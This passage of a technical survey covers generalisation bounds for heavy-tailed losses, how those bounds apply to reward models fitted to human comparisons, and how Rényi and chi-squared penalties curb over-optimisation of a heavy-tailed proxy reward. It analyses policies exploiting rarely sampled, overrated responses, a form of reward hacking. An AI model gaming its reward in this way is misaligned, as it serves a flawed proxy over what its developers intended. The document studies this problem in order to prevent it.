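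Similar bounds predate the recent work on language models. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) used Rényi divergence and f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio under Q. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy-tailed losses from a single bounded moment or a bounded variance. These bounds limit the average gap of a randomly drawn model and hold with high probability over the training data.

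*Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) instead considers pairs of examples in which a fair coin flip decides which member of each pair goes into the training data, and measures how much information the difference between the model's losses on the two examples gives about the flip. This mutual information is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so it stays finite even for a deterministic training algorithm. The bound treats loss differences below a threshold as bounded, and controls larger ones by combining a moment of the loss difference with an f-divergence version of the information. It therefore remains meaningful for losses without an MGF. With light tails, the threshold can be set so that large differences contribute little.

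### A divergence matched to the tail

Sub-Weibull tails are much lighter than power laws, so they allow a bound between one based on KL divergence and Hölder's, which grows exponentially. Suppose an event has a tiny probability p under Q and a larger probability ε under P. A sub-Weibull variable with index θ can take values of about (ln(1/p))^(1/θ) on this event, which can therefore add about ε·(ln(1/p))^(1/θ) to the average under P. The event adds only about ε·ln(1/p) to the KL divergence. In the selection example with a million candidates and θ = 1/2, it adds 13.8 to the average and 1 to the KL divergence.

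Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the logarithm to the matching power. Their shifted-log divergence is the average under Q of

f(L) = L·[ln(L + A)]^(1/θ),

where the shift A is a constant of at least 1 that keeps the logarithm from becoming negative. This equals the average of [ln(L + A)]^(1/θ) under P. With θ = 1/2, it averages the squared logarithm of the density ratio. Unlike a true divergence, it isn't zero when P and Q are identical. It is then [ln(1 + A)]^(1/θ), which for θ = 1/2 is 0.48 with A = 1 and 1.7 with A = e.

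The bound that uses this divergence is the decorrelation lemma. For a non-negative quantity r,

E_P[r] ≤ 2^(1/θ) · (shifted-log divergence) + E_Q[exp(r^θ)].

The last term takes the place of the MGF. For a sub-Weibull variable with index θ, it is finite once the variable is divided by a large enough scale. The lemma follows from an inequality for two non-negative numbers x and y:

xy ≤ 2^(1/θ)·x·[ln(x + A)]^(1/θ) + exp(y^θ).

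If y is at most [2·ln(x + A)]^(1/θ), the first term on the right is at least xy. If y is larger, then x is below exp(y^θ/2), so xy is below y·exp(y^θ/2), which is smaller than exp(y^θ) once y is large. The shift A covers the intermediate values of y for which this step fails. Setting x = L and y = r, then averaging under Q, gives the lemma.

Zhang and colleagues state the lemma for any A of at least 1, but the proof of the inequality uses a much larger shift. With m equal to 2/θ rounded up, the condition is

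A ≥ (2^(m−2) · m!)²,

which is 9,216 for θ = 1/2 and about 7 × 10¹² for θ = 1/4. A direct calculation shows that A = 1 is enough for θ = 1/2, because xy minus the first term on the right never exceeds 46 per cent of exp(√y). For θ = 1/4, however, A = 1 is too small. Suppose r equals 2,401 with probability 0.1 under Q and 0.64 under P, and is otherwise zero. The lemma with A = 1 would limit its average under P to about 275, but the average is about 1,537. For heavier tails, then, the size of the shift matters for whether the bound is true, as well as for how large it is.

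### From the lemma to a selection bound

To apply the lemma to selected scores, Zhang and colleagues define the scale K of a variable X as the smallest number for which the expectation of exp((|X|/K)^θ) is at most 2. For the Weibull tail exp(−√x), K is 4. Dividing the scores by K makes the last term of the lemma at most 2, so the selected score satisfies

E|X_W| ≤ K·(2^(1/θ)·I_f + 2),

where I_f is the shifted-log divergence between P and Q.

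They also compare I_f with Rényi information, which is more familiar and often easier to calculate. For order 2 and θ below 1, the steps are short. If A is at least exp(1/θ − 1), the function [ln(x + A)]^(1/θ) is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average under P is at most its value at the average of L. That average is exp(I₂). The result is

I_f ≤ [I₂ + ln(1 + A)]^(1/θ).

For θ = 1/2, the comparison requires A of at least e, which adds a constant of 1.31 nats to the information.

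The table compares three bounds on the average selected score in the earlier example, where θ = 1/2 and the selector picks the highest of n scores with probability 1/ln n.

| Candidates | True average | Hölder, order 2 | Shifted-log, A = 1 | Rényi, order 2, A = e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 48 | 157 |
| 10,000 | 12.4 | 51 | 99 | 602 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.0 | 326 | 159 | 1,569 |

All three bounds hold, unlike any bound based on mutual information alone. The shifted-log bound grows in proportion to ln n, the same rate as the true average. Replacing the shifted-log divergence with Rényi information gives a bound that grows as (ln n)². Hölder's bound grows far faster, roughly as √n/ln n, but it starts so much lower that it stays below the Rényi bound until there are more than 100 million candidates. With A = 9,216, the shifted-log bound would be about 1,340 for 100 candidates and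 1,390 for a million.

The Rényi version performs better when the selector always picks the highest score. Rényi information of every order then equals ln n, as does ordinary mutual information, so the bound grows as (ln n)^(1/θ), the same rate as the expected maximum of n Weibull scores.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the maximum directly, without any measure of information:

E[max |Xᵢ|] ≤ K·[ln(n + exp(1/θ − 1))]^(1/θ).

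The usual proof bounds the expected maximum by applying Jensen's inequality to exp(x^θ), which is convex when θ is 1 or more. When θ is below 1, the function is convex only beyond a certain point (x = 1 for θ = 1/2), so the heavy-tailed proof replaces it with a constant up to that point. For 100 scores with the tail exp(−√x), the resulting bound is 86 and the true expected maximum is 28.5. For a million scores, the bound is 763 and the true value is 209. Earlier proofs took an extra step that multiplied the bound by at least 9.9·Γ(1/θ + 1) in large samples, or about 20 for θ = 1/2.

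This maximal inequality applies to any selector, including one that ignores the data, because it assumes the worst choice. An information bound can be much smaller when the algorithm uses little of the data, but only if this advantage outweighs its larger constants. It does not in the selection example with A = e, where the maximal inequality gives 86 for 100 candidates and 763 for a million, about half the corresponding Rényi bounds.

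### The generalisation gap for heavy-tailed losses

When every fixed model's loss, minus its mean, is sub-Weibull with a scale of at most K, the same method gives a bound on the average absolute size of the gap:

E|G| ≤ (M/√n)·K·(2^(1/θ)·I_f + 4),

where M depends only on θ. The bound falls as 1/√n, like the classical one, but the dependence on information is steeper when θ is small. With θ = 2, it reduces to the classical bound up to constants.

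The added 4 is partly unavoidable. If a developer fixes a model before seeing any data, its gap averages zero, but on any particular dataset the training loss differs from the expected loss by an amount of order σ/√n, so the average *absolute* gap is positive. The classical bound is zero in this case, so it cannot be a limit on the average absolute gap, as Zhang and colleagues print it. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* states it as a limit on the absolute value of the average gap.

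Zhang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. This version contains the term [ln(3/δ)]^(1/θ), so requiring higher confidence loosens the bound more when the tails are heavier. With δ = 0.001, the term is 2.8 for a sub-Gaussian loss (θ = 2), 8.0 for a sub-exponential loss (θ = 1) and 64 for a loss with θ = 1/2.

### Chaining

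These single-step bounds don't help when W is a continuous, deterministic function of the data. The exact value of W then reveals so much about the dataset that the Rényi and shifted-log information are infinite, like the ordinary mutual information. Chaining avoids the problem by measuring the information at several levels of precision.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an average of heavy-tailed observations, clipped to between −1 and 1. The exact average carries infinite information. At level k, we divide the interval into 2^k cells and record only which cell contains the average. The order-2 Rényi information between the data and the cell is then about k·ln 2.

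The bound follows the selected model through these cells:

1. At each level, choose one representative model in every cell.
2. Write the score of the selected model as the sum of the changes from each level's representative to the next.
3. Apply the selection bound to each change, using the information in the cell at that level.
4. Add the results.

The method assumes that similar models have similar scores, so that the difference between two scores is sub-Weibull with a scale of at most C times the distance between the models. The distances halve at each level, which gives

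E[X_W] ≤ C·R·Σₖ 2^(−(k−1))·(2^(1/θ)·I_f(Wₖ;S) + 2),

where R is the radius of the whole set, Wₖ is the cell at level k, and the scores have mean zero. In the clipped-average example with θ = 1/2, the squared information grows as k², but the factor 2^(−(k−1)) shrinks faster. The information terms, without their constants, add up to (ln 2)²·(1 + 4/2 + 9/4 + …), which is 5.8.

Dudley's entropy bound, an older method, uses the number of cells needed to cover the whole set at each level, so it allows for the worst possible choice. Zhang and colleagues extend it to heavy tails by raising the logarithm of this number to the power 1/θ instead of 1/2. Chaining with information can improve on this bound when the algorithm's choice depends only weakly on the data.

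### How large are the constants?

Zhang and colleagues test the chained bound on a small example. A random point in the plane has two independent coordinates, each drawn from a distribution with the tail exp(−√x). The score of a direction is the point's projection onto it, so the best direction is the one from the origin to the point. A selector picks the best direction with probability ε and a random one otherwise.

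| Quantity | ε = 1/20 | ε = 1/100 | ε = 1/400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average score | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Single-step information bound | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Entropy bound | 832 | 832 | 832 |
| Chained information bound | 71.9 | 71.1 | 71.1 |

The chained bound is finite and far below the entropy bound, but it is 400 times the true average at ε = 1/20 and about 7,900 times at ε = 1/400. Even a selector that always picked the best direction would average only 3.6, a twentieth of the chained bound. The bound also barely changes with the dependence it is meant to measure. As ε falls from 1/20 to 1/400, the true average falls by a factor of 20, while the bound falls by about 1 per cent.

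With C = 4√2, a radius of π, and the theorem's constant of 5.01 for θ = 1/2, the formula gives the published entropy bound of 832.

The published chained values don't follow from the theorem in the same way, apparently because the table omits the constant that the shift A contributes even when the choice is independent of the data. With the same C and radius, the "+2" at each level adds up to 16√2·π, or 71.09. This is the entire published value at ε = 1/400, which leaves nothing for the constant. At larger ε, the excess over 71.09 closely matches order-2 Rényi information with no added constant. The next table shows the lowest value the chained bound could take if the constant were included.

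| Version for θ = 1/2 | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|
| Published table, apparently without the constant | 71 |
| Shifted-log, A = 1 | 139 |
| Rényi, order 2, A = e | 316 |
| Either version, A = 9,216 | 11,900 |

The chained bound still improves on the entropy bound of 832 with the smaller shifts, but it is 14 times worse with the shift that the published proof requires. The example also doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because its coordinates have mean 2 and the theorem requires mean-zero scores. Subtracting the means would lower the true value at ε = 1/20 from 0.18 to about 0.065.

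The constants grow quickly as the tail becomes heavier. For θ = 1/4, the shift in the published proof makes the selection bound at least 12 million times the scale K, even if the selector ignores the data. A better proof could reduce this figure, since the shift required for θ = 1/2 is far smaller than the published one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the exponents and constants of their Rényi bounds can be improved. In the selection example, the Rényi bound grows as (ln n)² and the shifted-log bound as ln n, which suggests that the Rényi exponent can be too large when an algorithm picks an extreme value only occasionally.

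## What do the bounds say about a reward fitted to comparisons?

A generalisation bound applies to a loss, and developers usually fit rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss. Whether this loss has a heavy tail depends on the reward gaps the fitted model assigns. Developers can switch to a bounded loss, for which the classical bound holds, but this can bias the reward. They can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and measure information differently, which gives a much looser bound.

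### The tail of the preference loss

As before, let g be the fitted reward of the response marked as better, minus that of the other. The loss is −log σ(g) = ln(1 + exp(−g)), and it satisfies

max(0, −g) ≤ loss ≤ ln 2 + max(0, −g).

The loss is at most ln 2 plus the size of the gap, so if the fitted gaps are sub-Weibull with index θ, the loss is too. A large gap produces a large loss only when the item with the lower fitted reward is labeled as preferred.

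If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the loss of the true reward has a light tail even when the reward has a heavy one. The loss exceeds x only if the annotator picks a response whose probability of winning is below exp(−x), which happens with probability below exp(−x). This bound no longer holds if a share ε of labels is flipped at random, because the loss then exceeds x with probability at least ε times the probability that the reward gap between the two responses exceeds x. For example, if the gap exceeds x with probability exp(−√x) and 5 per cent of labels are flipped, the loss exceeds 100 in at least two comparisons per million. Without flips, the probability is below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

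The bounds also require a tail condition to hold for every reward the developer might have fitted. Some of those rewards rank many pairs wrongly by a wide margin, so even if every label is correct, their loss is as heavy-tailed as the gap in reward between the two responses in a pair. Doubling a reward doubles its gaps, so no single scale in the tail condition works for every candidate unless the developer limits the size of the reward.

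### Using a bounded loss

Suppose a developer clips the loss at 5, has 100,000 comparisons, and fits a reward that contains 1,000 nats of information about them. A loss between 0 and 5 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 2.5, so the classical bound on the expected generalisation gap is

√(2 × 2.5² × 1,000/100,000) ≈ 0.35.

This guarantee is loose, because the bound is half of ln 2 (0.69), the loss of a reward that scores all responses equally. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take 5 million comparisons, or a reward that contains only 20 nats. Large networks may contain far more than 1,000 nats. If people were evenly split on every pair and the network memorised all 100,000 labels, it would contain at least 69,000 nats, and the bound would be 2.9.

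Clipping also biases the reward. Suppose that 99 per cent of people prefer A to B. The correct reward gap between them, 4.6, gives an average loss of 0.056. As the gap grows without limit, the average loss approaches 0.05, because clipping caps the loss at 5 for the one vote in a hundred that favours B. Minimising the clipped loss therefore produces an infinite gap. The same happens on any pair where more than about 98.2 per cent of people agree.

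Capping the fitted gaps avoids this problem. If no gap exceeds 5 in size, the ordinary loss varies by at most 5, so the bound of 0.35 applies without clipping. The bias then goes the other way, because a 99.9 per cent preference gets a gap of 5 instead of 6.9. The cap must be small to be useful. For example, the final-layer features that Im and Li measured differ by at most about 280, so a weight vector of length 1 allows gaps of up to about 280, which raises the bound to about 20.

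The earlier loss, −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(g)], which includes random flips in the likelihood, is also bounded, and it avoids this bias if the flip rate ε is right. The table gives the classical bound for several losses with 100,000 comparisons and 1,000 nats. Each bound applies to its own loss, so a smaller bound doesn't mean a better reward.

| Loss | Range of values | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
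| Bradley-Terry, gaps unlimited | Unlimited above | None |
| rDPO, gaps unlimited | Unlimited above and below | None |
| Bradley-Terry, clipped at 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps capped at 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Share of pairs ranked wrongly | 1 | 0.07 |

The bound in the last row holds for any reward, however heavy its tail, because each pair is ranked either correctly or incorrectly. Accuracy on new comparisons is therefore easier to guarantee than the size of the gaps in reward.

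The unclipped Bradley-Terry loss still has a one-sided guarantee. It is never negative, so the earlier bound √(2·m·I/n) limits how far the training loss falls below the true loss on average, where m is the largest average squared loss of any candidate. If the sizes of all candidates' reward gaps have the tail exp(−√x), m is at most about 27 and the average shortfall is at most 0.74. This guarantee does not cover the rDPO loss, which falls without limit as the reward gap g grows, so a few correctly labelled pairs with enormous gaps can make the training loss misleadingly low.

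### Keeping the loss and changing the information measure

Zhang and colleagues prove their bounds for sub-Weibull losses in general and do not apply them to a reward fitted to comparisons. The sketch below applies them to that case. It is derived here from their results and is not a published theorem.

1. Assume that the gaps of every candidate reward are sub-Weibull with index θ and a common scale. The loss is at most ln 2 plus the size of the gap, so each candidate's loss, minus its mean, is sub-Weibull with the same index and some scale K.
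2. Apply the earlier bound on the average absolute generalisation gap, E|G|, for sub-Weibull losses. It contains the shifted-log divergence and a constant M that depends only on θ.
3. Replace the shifted-log divergence with the Rényi information I₂ plus a constant C, raised to the power 1/θ.

The result is

E|G| ≤ (MK/√n) · (2^(1/θ)·[I₂ + C]^(1/θ) + 4).

For θ = 1/2, the constant C can be 1.31. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is then 0.08·MK for 1 nat of information, 1.6·MK for 10 nats and about 12,700·MK for 1,000 nats. When the information is large, ten times as much makes the bound about 100 times as large, compared with about 3 times when θ = 2. The bound is therefore useful only if the fitted reward contains very little information about its training data.

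For the Bradley-Terry loss, the one-sided bound limits average overfitting much better. The sketch adds a limit on the average absolute gap. It also covers rDPO, whose loss is at most ln 2 plus (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the size of the gap.

### Catoni's mean and PAC-Bayes bounds

The idea of changing the estimator to escape light-tail assumptions is older than either of these bounds, and Catoni's robust mean grew out of it. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution ρ over models, which the developer chooses after seeing the data, and compare it with a distribution ρ₀ fixed beforehand. For a loss between 0 and 5, a standard version limits the average generalisation gap under ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

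5 · √([KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

With 100,000 comparisons, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.355, almost the same as the classical bound. The two are closely related because the average KL divergence equals the mutual information when ρ₀ is the average of ρ over all possible datasets. A developer can calculate the KL divergence directly in simple cases. If ρ₀ and ρ add normal noise with standard deviation s to the initial and fitted weights respectively, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2s². With s = 0.1, a distance of about 4.5 gives a divergence of 1,000 nats.

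Catoni explains the origin of the robust mean in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010). Truncated estimators had turned out not to need sub-Gaussian tails, which prompted a study of the simpler problem of estimating a mean. The paper uses PAC-Bayes theorems to combine several estimates from the same sample without splitting it.

Holland later built a PAC-Bayes theory for heavy-tailed losses on Catoni's technique, in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019). According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), it replaces each loss ℓ with s·ψ(ℓ/s), where s is a scale and

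ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for |u| ≤ √2, with ψ constant beyond those points.

With s = 10, a loss of 1 counts as 0.998, a loss of 5 as 4.8, and any loss above about 14 as 9.4. This limits the effect of any one extreme comparison and barely changes the loss on ordinary ones.

According to the 2021 introduction, the resulting bound is very similar to the one for bounded losses, and its rate is no slower. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* is more cautious, noting that Holland assumes bounded second and third moments, that the bound applies to an estimate other than the average training loss, and that one of the bound's terms may grow with the number of samples.

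Other PAC-Bayes work changes the divergence or the proof. In 2016, Bégin and colleagues published bounds based on Rényi divergence. *Simpler PAC-Bayesian bounds for hostile data* (Alquier and Guedj, 2018) replaces KL divergence with divergences based on powers of the density ratio, so its bounds handle heavier tails and some kinds of dependent data. *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2023) requires only a bounded variance.

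Developers who can set aside fresh comparisons don't need an information term, because the fitted reward is independent of those comparisons. With 5,000 fresh pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points. The average loss on these pairs can still be unreliable if the gaps are heavy-tailed. Catoni's mean can help because the task is only to estimate a mean.

### Published guarantees for ranking and reward parameters

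Im and Li give a guarantee for the share of pairs that a model ranks wrongly after training on randomly flipped labels. In their theory, the model chooses between two fixed tokens, and the features of the two kinds of example cluster around different directions on a sphere. Training lasts for a limited number of steps. The more tightly the features cluster, the larger the concentration γ. With d features, the share of wrong rankings is at most a constant times

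exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))).

For d = 4,096, the exponential is 0.0024 when γ = 1/8 and about 10⁻¹⁰ when γ = 1/4. For d = 512 and γ = 1/8, it is 0.47, so the guarantee is weak.

The flip rate ε doesn't appear in this limit, but it must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Ignoring logarithms, the number of comparisons required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 requires about 16 times as many comparisons. Im and Li also trained whole language models on statements about particular behaviours. When the features of the two classes were further apart, more labels could be flipped before accuracy fell, as the theory predicts. The guarantee covers only the order of the responses, so the gaps between their fitted rewards can be wrong by any amount.

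Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the parameters of a reward fitted by maximum likelihood. For a reward that is linear in d features, their theorem limits the root-mean-square error in the fitted gaps, over the pairs in the dataset, to

(1/ζ) · √([d + 2√(d·ln(2/δ)) + 2·ln(2/δ)]/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ζ is the smallest value of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) that any candidate reward gives on the data. The table shows the result for 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05.

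| Largest gap any candidate can assign | 1/ζ | Bound on the error in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 150 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 840 |

When the largest gap is 5, the bound on the error already exceeds the gap. If gaps are unlimited, ζ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward and its first two derivatives are bounded. The guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues give for rDPO is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) and contains a similar exponential factor.

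Chen and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear rewards. They report that, for these rewards, an earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues leaves an error that doesn't vanish with more data. Their theorem also requires the comparisons to vary in every direction of the parameter space. This is impossible if the model has more parameters than comparisons, so the theorem doesn't cover a network with billions of weights trained on 100,000 pairs.

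In a small test, Chen and colleagues used the same condition to choose which comparisons to collect. They fitted a reward with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot. After training on 100 comparisons, the reward ranked 73 per cent of pairs correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77 per cent, while adding 50 samples chosen to cover poorly explored directions instead raised it to 96 per cent.

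### Published guarantees for the trained policy

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse how well a policy does on new prompts. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced. Ignoring logarithms, the policy falls short of the best one by order 1/√n in reward minus the KL penalty, where n is the number of training prompts, not comparisons. The analysis assumes that the true reward of every response is available, so it leaves out errors in a fitted reward. It also assumes that the reward is linear, with bounded features and weights, and that the features of the training prompts nearly cover those of new prompts.

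For policies trained by gradient steps, Li and colleagues add a term to the bound that shrinks slowly with the number of steps. Reducing this term to the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, takes about n² steps if each step uses every prompt and about n⁴ if each step uses one. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* is the closest to a limit on what comparisons can achieve. It assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

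σ · √(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 0.01, the gain is at most 3.9σ from 100,000 comparisons and at most 4.5σ from a million. If the KL budget is 2 nats, the gain is at most 2σ regardless of the number of comparisons. The result holds for any method of fitting a reward, with or without Bradley-Terry noise in the answers.

The paper also constructs a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. In its experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller models learned from the labels. A curve of the predicted form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

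This theorem allows unbounded rewards, but its proof uses the moment-generating function of a normal distribution. If true rewards were heavy-tailed, the bound based on K would fail for the same reason as in catastrophic Goodhart. A bound based on M would still hold, because the gain can't exceed the expected amount by which the best compared response that suits the prompt exceeds the mean. For sub-Weibull rewards, the maximal inequality gives a bound that grows as (log M)^(1/θ).

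| Work | What the guarantee limits | Unbounded rewards allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Im and Li | Share of pairs ranked wrongly | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Error in policy parameters and loss of reward | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Error in reward parameters and loss of reward | No |
| Li and colleagues | Shortfall of the policy on new prompts | No |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Gain in true reward | Yes, if normally distributed |

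None of these results covers a heavy-tailed reward fitted to comparisons. Zhang and colleagues allow heavy-tailed rewards in their theorems about policies, but they assume the reward is given and its tail is known, and don't estimate the reward from comparisons. A theorem that covers this case would have to start from comparisons with some wrong labels and bound the tail of the fitted reward's error on responses from the reference policy.

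### Errors on rare responses

A bound on the average loss doesn't close this gap, because errors on rare responses barely change the loss. Suppose the reference policy produces one kind of response once in a million, and the fitted reward overrates it by 1,000. About two pairs in a million contain such a response. Even if annotators reject it every time, it adds about 0.002 to the expected loss, far less than the bound of 0.35. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such response. Yet a policy that produces it 1 per cent of the time gains about 10 in proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy.

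Overrating can also add almost nothing to the loss on common pairs. If the true gap is 10 and the fitted gap is 20, the expected loss on that pair rises by only 0.0004, because people rarely choose the worse response. But with β = 1, the best policy for the fitted reward multiplies the odds of the better response by about 500 million, compared with 22,000 for the true reward.

Some guarantees account for rare responses with a coverage coefficient, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Zhan and colleagues. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the average error in the gap on responses from the target policy to the root-mean-square error on the data. In the example above, the root-mean-square error on the data is about 1.4. The average error is 1,000 for a policy that always produces the overrated response, so the coefficient is at least 700. Chen and colleagues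 note that the coefficient is hard to compute, partly because it depends on the unknown true reward.

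## Can a different penalty keep a heavy-tailed reward in check?

Developers can also add robustness after fitting the reward, by changing the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit while barely increasing its KL divergence from the reference policy. Limiting the Rényi or chi-squared divergence instead prevents this for many heavy tails, because both rise steeply when a policy makes a rare response common. However, most of the guarantees concern the proxy reward, and the main experiments don't separate the effect of the kind of penalty from the effect of its strength.

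### How each penalty reshapes the policy

Let L be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has L = exp(r/β)/Z for a response with reward r, but the normalizing constant Z is infinite when the reward has a heavy tail.

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy when a limit ε on the Rényi divergence of order α replaces the KL penalty. The limit requires the average of L^α under the reference policy to be at most exp((α − 1)ε). By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the best L for each response maximises

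(r − t)·L − μ·L^α,

where the constants t and μ make the probabilities sum to one and keep the divergence within the limit. If r is at most t, the best L is zero. Otherwise, setting the slope to zero gives

L = ((r − t)/(αμ))^(1/(α − 1)).

Responses with rewards at or below the threshold t get zero probability. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At order 2 and a limit of 0.51 nats, t is 0 and the probabilities become 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With a looser limit, t rises and the middle response loses probability too. At 1.10 nats, the policy produces only the best response.

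Extreme rewards are restrained because L grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. The threshold doesn't restrain them. With t = 0 and α = 2, L is 100 times as large for a reward of 1,000 as for a reward of 10. The factor is 10,000 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = 3. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the factor is exp(990).

### The cost of making a rare response common

In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy raised the probability of a group of overrated responses from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. The table gives that policy's divergence from the reference policy at several orders.

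| Order α | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0017 |
| 1.1 | 0.0052 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 17.4 |
| Infinite | 18.4 |

At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average of L², and that average is about (10⁻⁴)²/10⁻¹² = 10⁴. If this divergence were limited to 0.0017 nats, the policy could raise the group's probability only to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. That would add about 0.08 to the average reward, compared with about 200 under a KL limit of the same size.

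A high order also restricts useful changes, because the divergence doesn't depend on whether a response is excellent or merely overrated. For example, if the reference policy produces an excellent response once in 1,000 attempts, a limit of 1 nat lets the new policy produce it up to about 22 per cent of the time under KL, 4 per cent at order 2, and 0.27 per cent at infinite order. At infinite order, no response may become more than e times as likely.

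### Which tails each order covers

By Hölder's inequality, a limit at order α bounds the average reward if the reward's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite under the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues assume this moment is finite when they derive the best policy. A power law with tail 1/xᵃ has finite moments only below order a, so this condition requires α to exceed a/(a − 1).

| Tail of the proxy reward | Orders that bound the average reward |
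|---|---|
| Sub-Weibull or lognormal | Every order above 1 |
| 1/x³ | Above 1.5 |
| 1/x² | Above 2 |
| 1/x^1.5 | Above 3 |
| 1/x^1.1 | Above 11 |

If the order is too low, a policy can still gain a large average reward at a tiny divergence, as it can with KL. With a tail of 1/x^1.5, one response in 10¹⁸ scores above 10¹². Raising the probability of such responses to 10⁻¹⁰ adds at least 100 to the average reward, but the divergence at order 2 is only 0.01 nats. More extreme responses give larger gains at an even smaller divergence. At order 4, which is high enough for this tail, the same change gives a divergence of 10.7 nats.

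Developers would therefore need to know roughly how heavy the tail is before choosing α, and they can't reliably learn this from the measurements described earlier. Infinite order is the safest choice because it needs only a finite mean, but it restricts useful changes the most.

### A limit and a penalty are not equivalent

The protection above comes from a hard limit on the divergence. In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty instead. Zhang and colleagues do this in their experiments, where the policy maximises the average reward minus β times the Rényi divergence. With a heavy-tailed reward, this objective has no maximum for any order of the divergence.

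If the reward has the tail exp(−√x), the reference policy produces responses scoring above 10,000 with probability exp(−100). A policy that produces only those responses, in their original proportions, has L = exp(100) for each of them and a divergence of 100 nats at every order, including KL. With β = 1, its average reward minus the penalty is at least 9,900. Raising the threshold to a million gives at least 999,000, and the value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

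The Rényi penalty still offers some protection. At a suitable order, the average reward can grow without limit only if the divergence grows too, which is not the case under KL. A developer who tracks the divergence would therefore see the policy moving away from the reference policy.

Chi-squared divergence avoids this problem. It is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), so a limit on one is a limit on the other, but as a penalty, chi-squared grows exponentially with the Rényi divergence. The policy that scores above 10,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about exp(100), far more than its gain in reward. For any reward with a finite standard deviation σ, the average reward minus β·χ² can't exceed the reference policy's average by more than σ²/(4β).

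### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into a variant of DPO called χPO. The best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses zero probability, which prevents the substitution that DPO uses to replace rewards with probability ratios. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term, which keeps every probability above zero. The reward then satisfies

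r = β·(L + ln L) + a constant for each prompt.

In DPO, the bracket contains only ln L. The only changes to the loss are the added L and the clipping of very large reward gaps.

If the rewards of responses to a prompt span a range R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

An example adapted from the paper shows why this matters when data are limited. The reference policy produces a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses 0.05 per cent of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one of the rare responses, and 0 for everything else. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14 per cent chance of containing neither rare response, which would leave the developer unable to tell which one is good. Suppose the fitted reward swaps their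 rewards, and β = 0.05.

| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. DPO makes the safe response less likely, although that response is the best one in the data. With β = 0.1, DPO would produce the safe response 87 per cent of the time, but Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO fails at every β.

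Their guarantee compares χPO with any chosen target policy. Ignoring logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is of order

V·exp(2R) · √(C/n),

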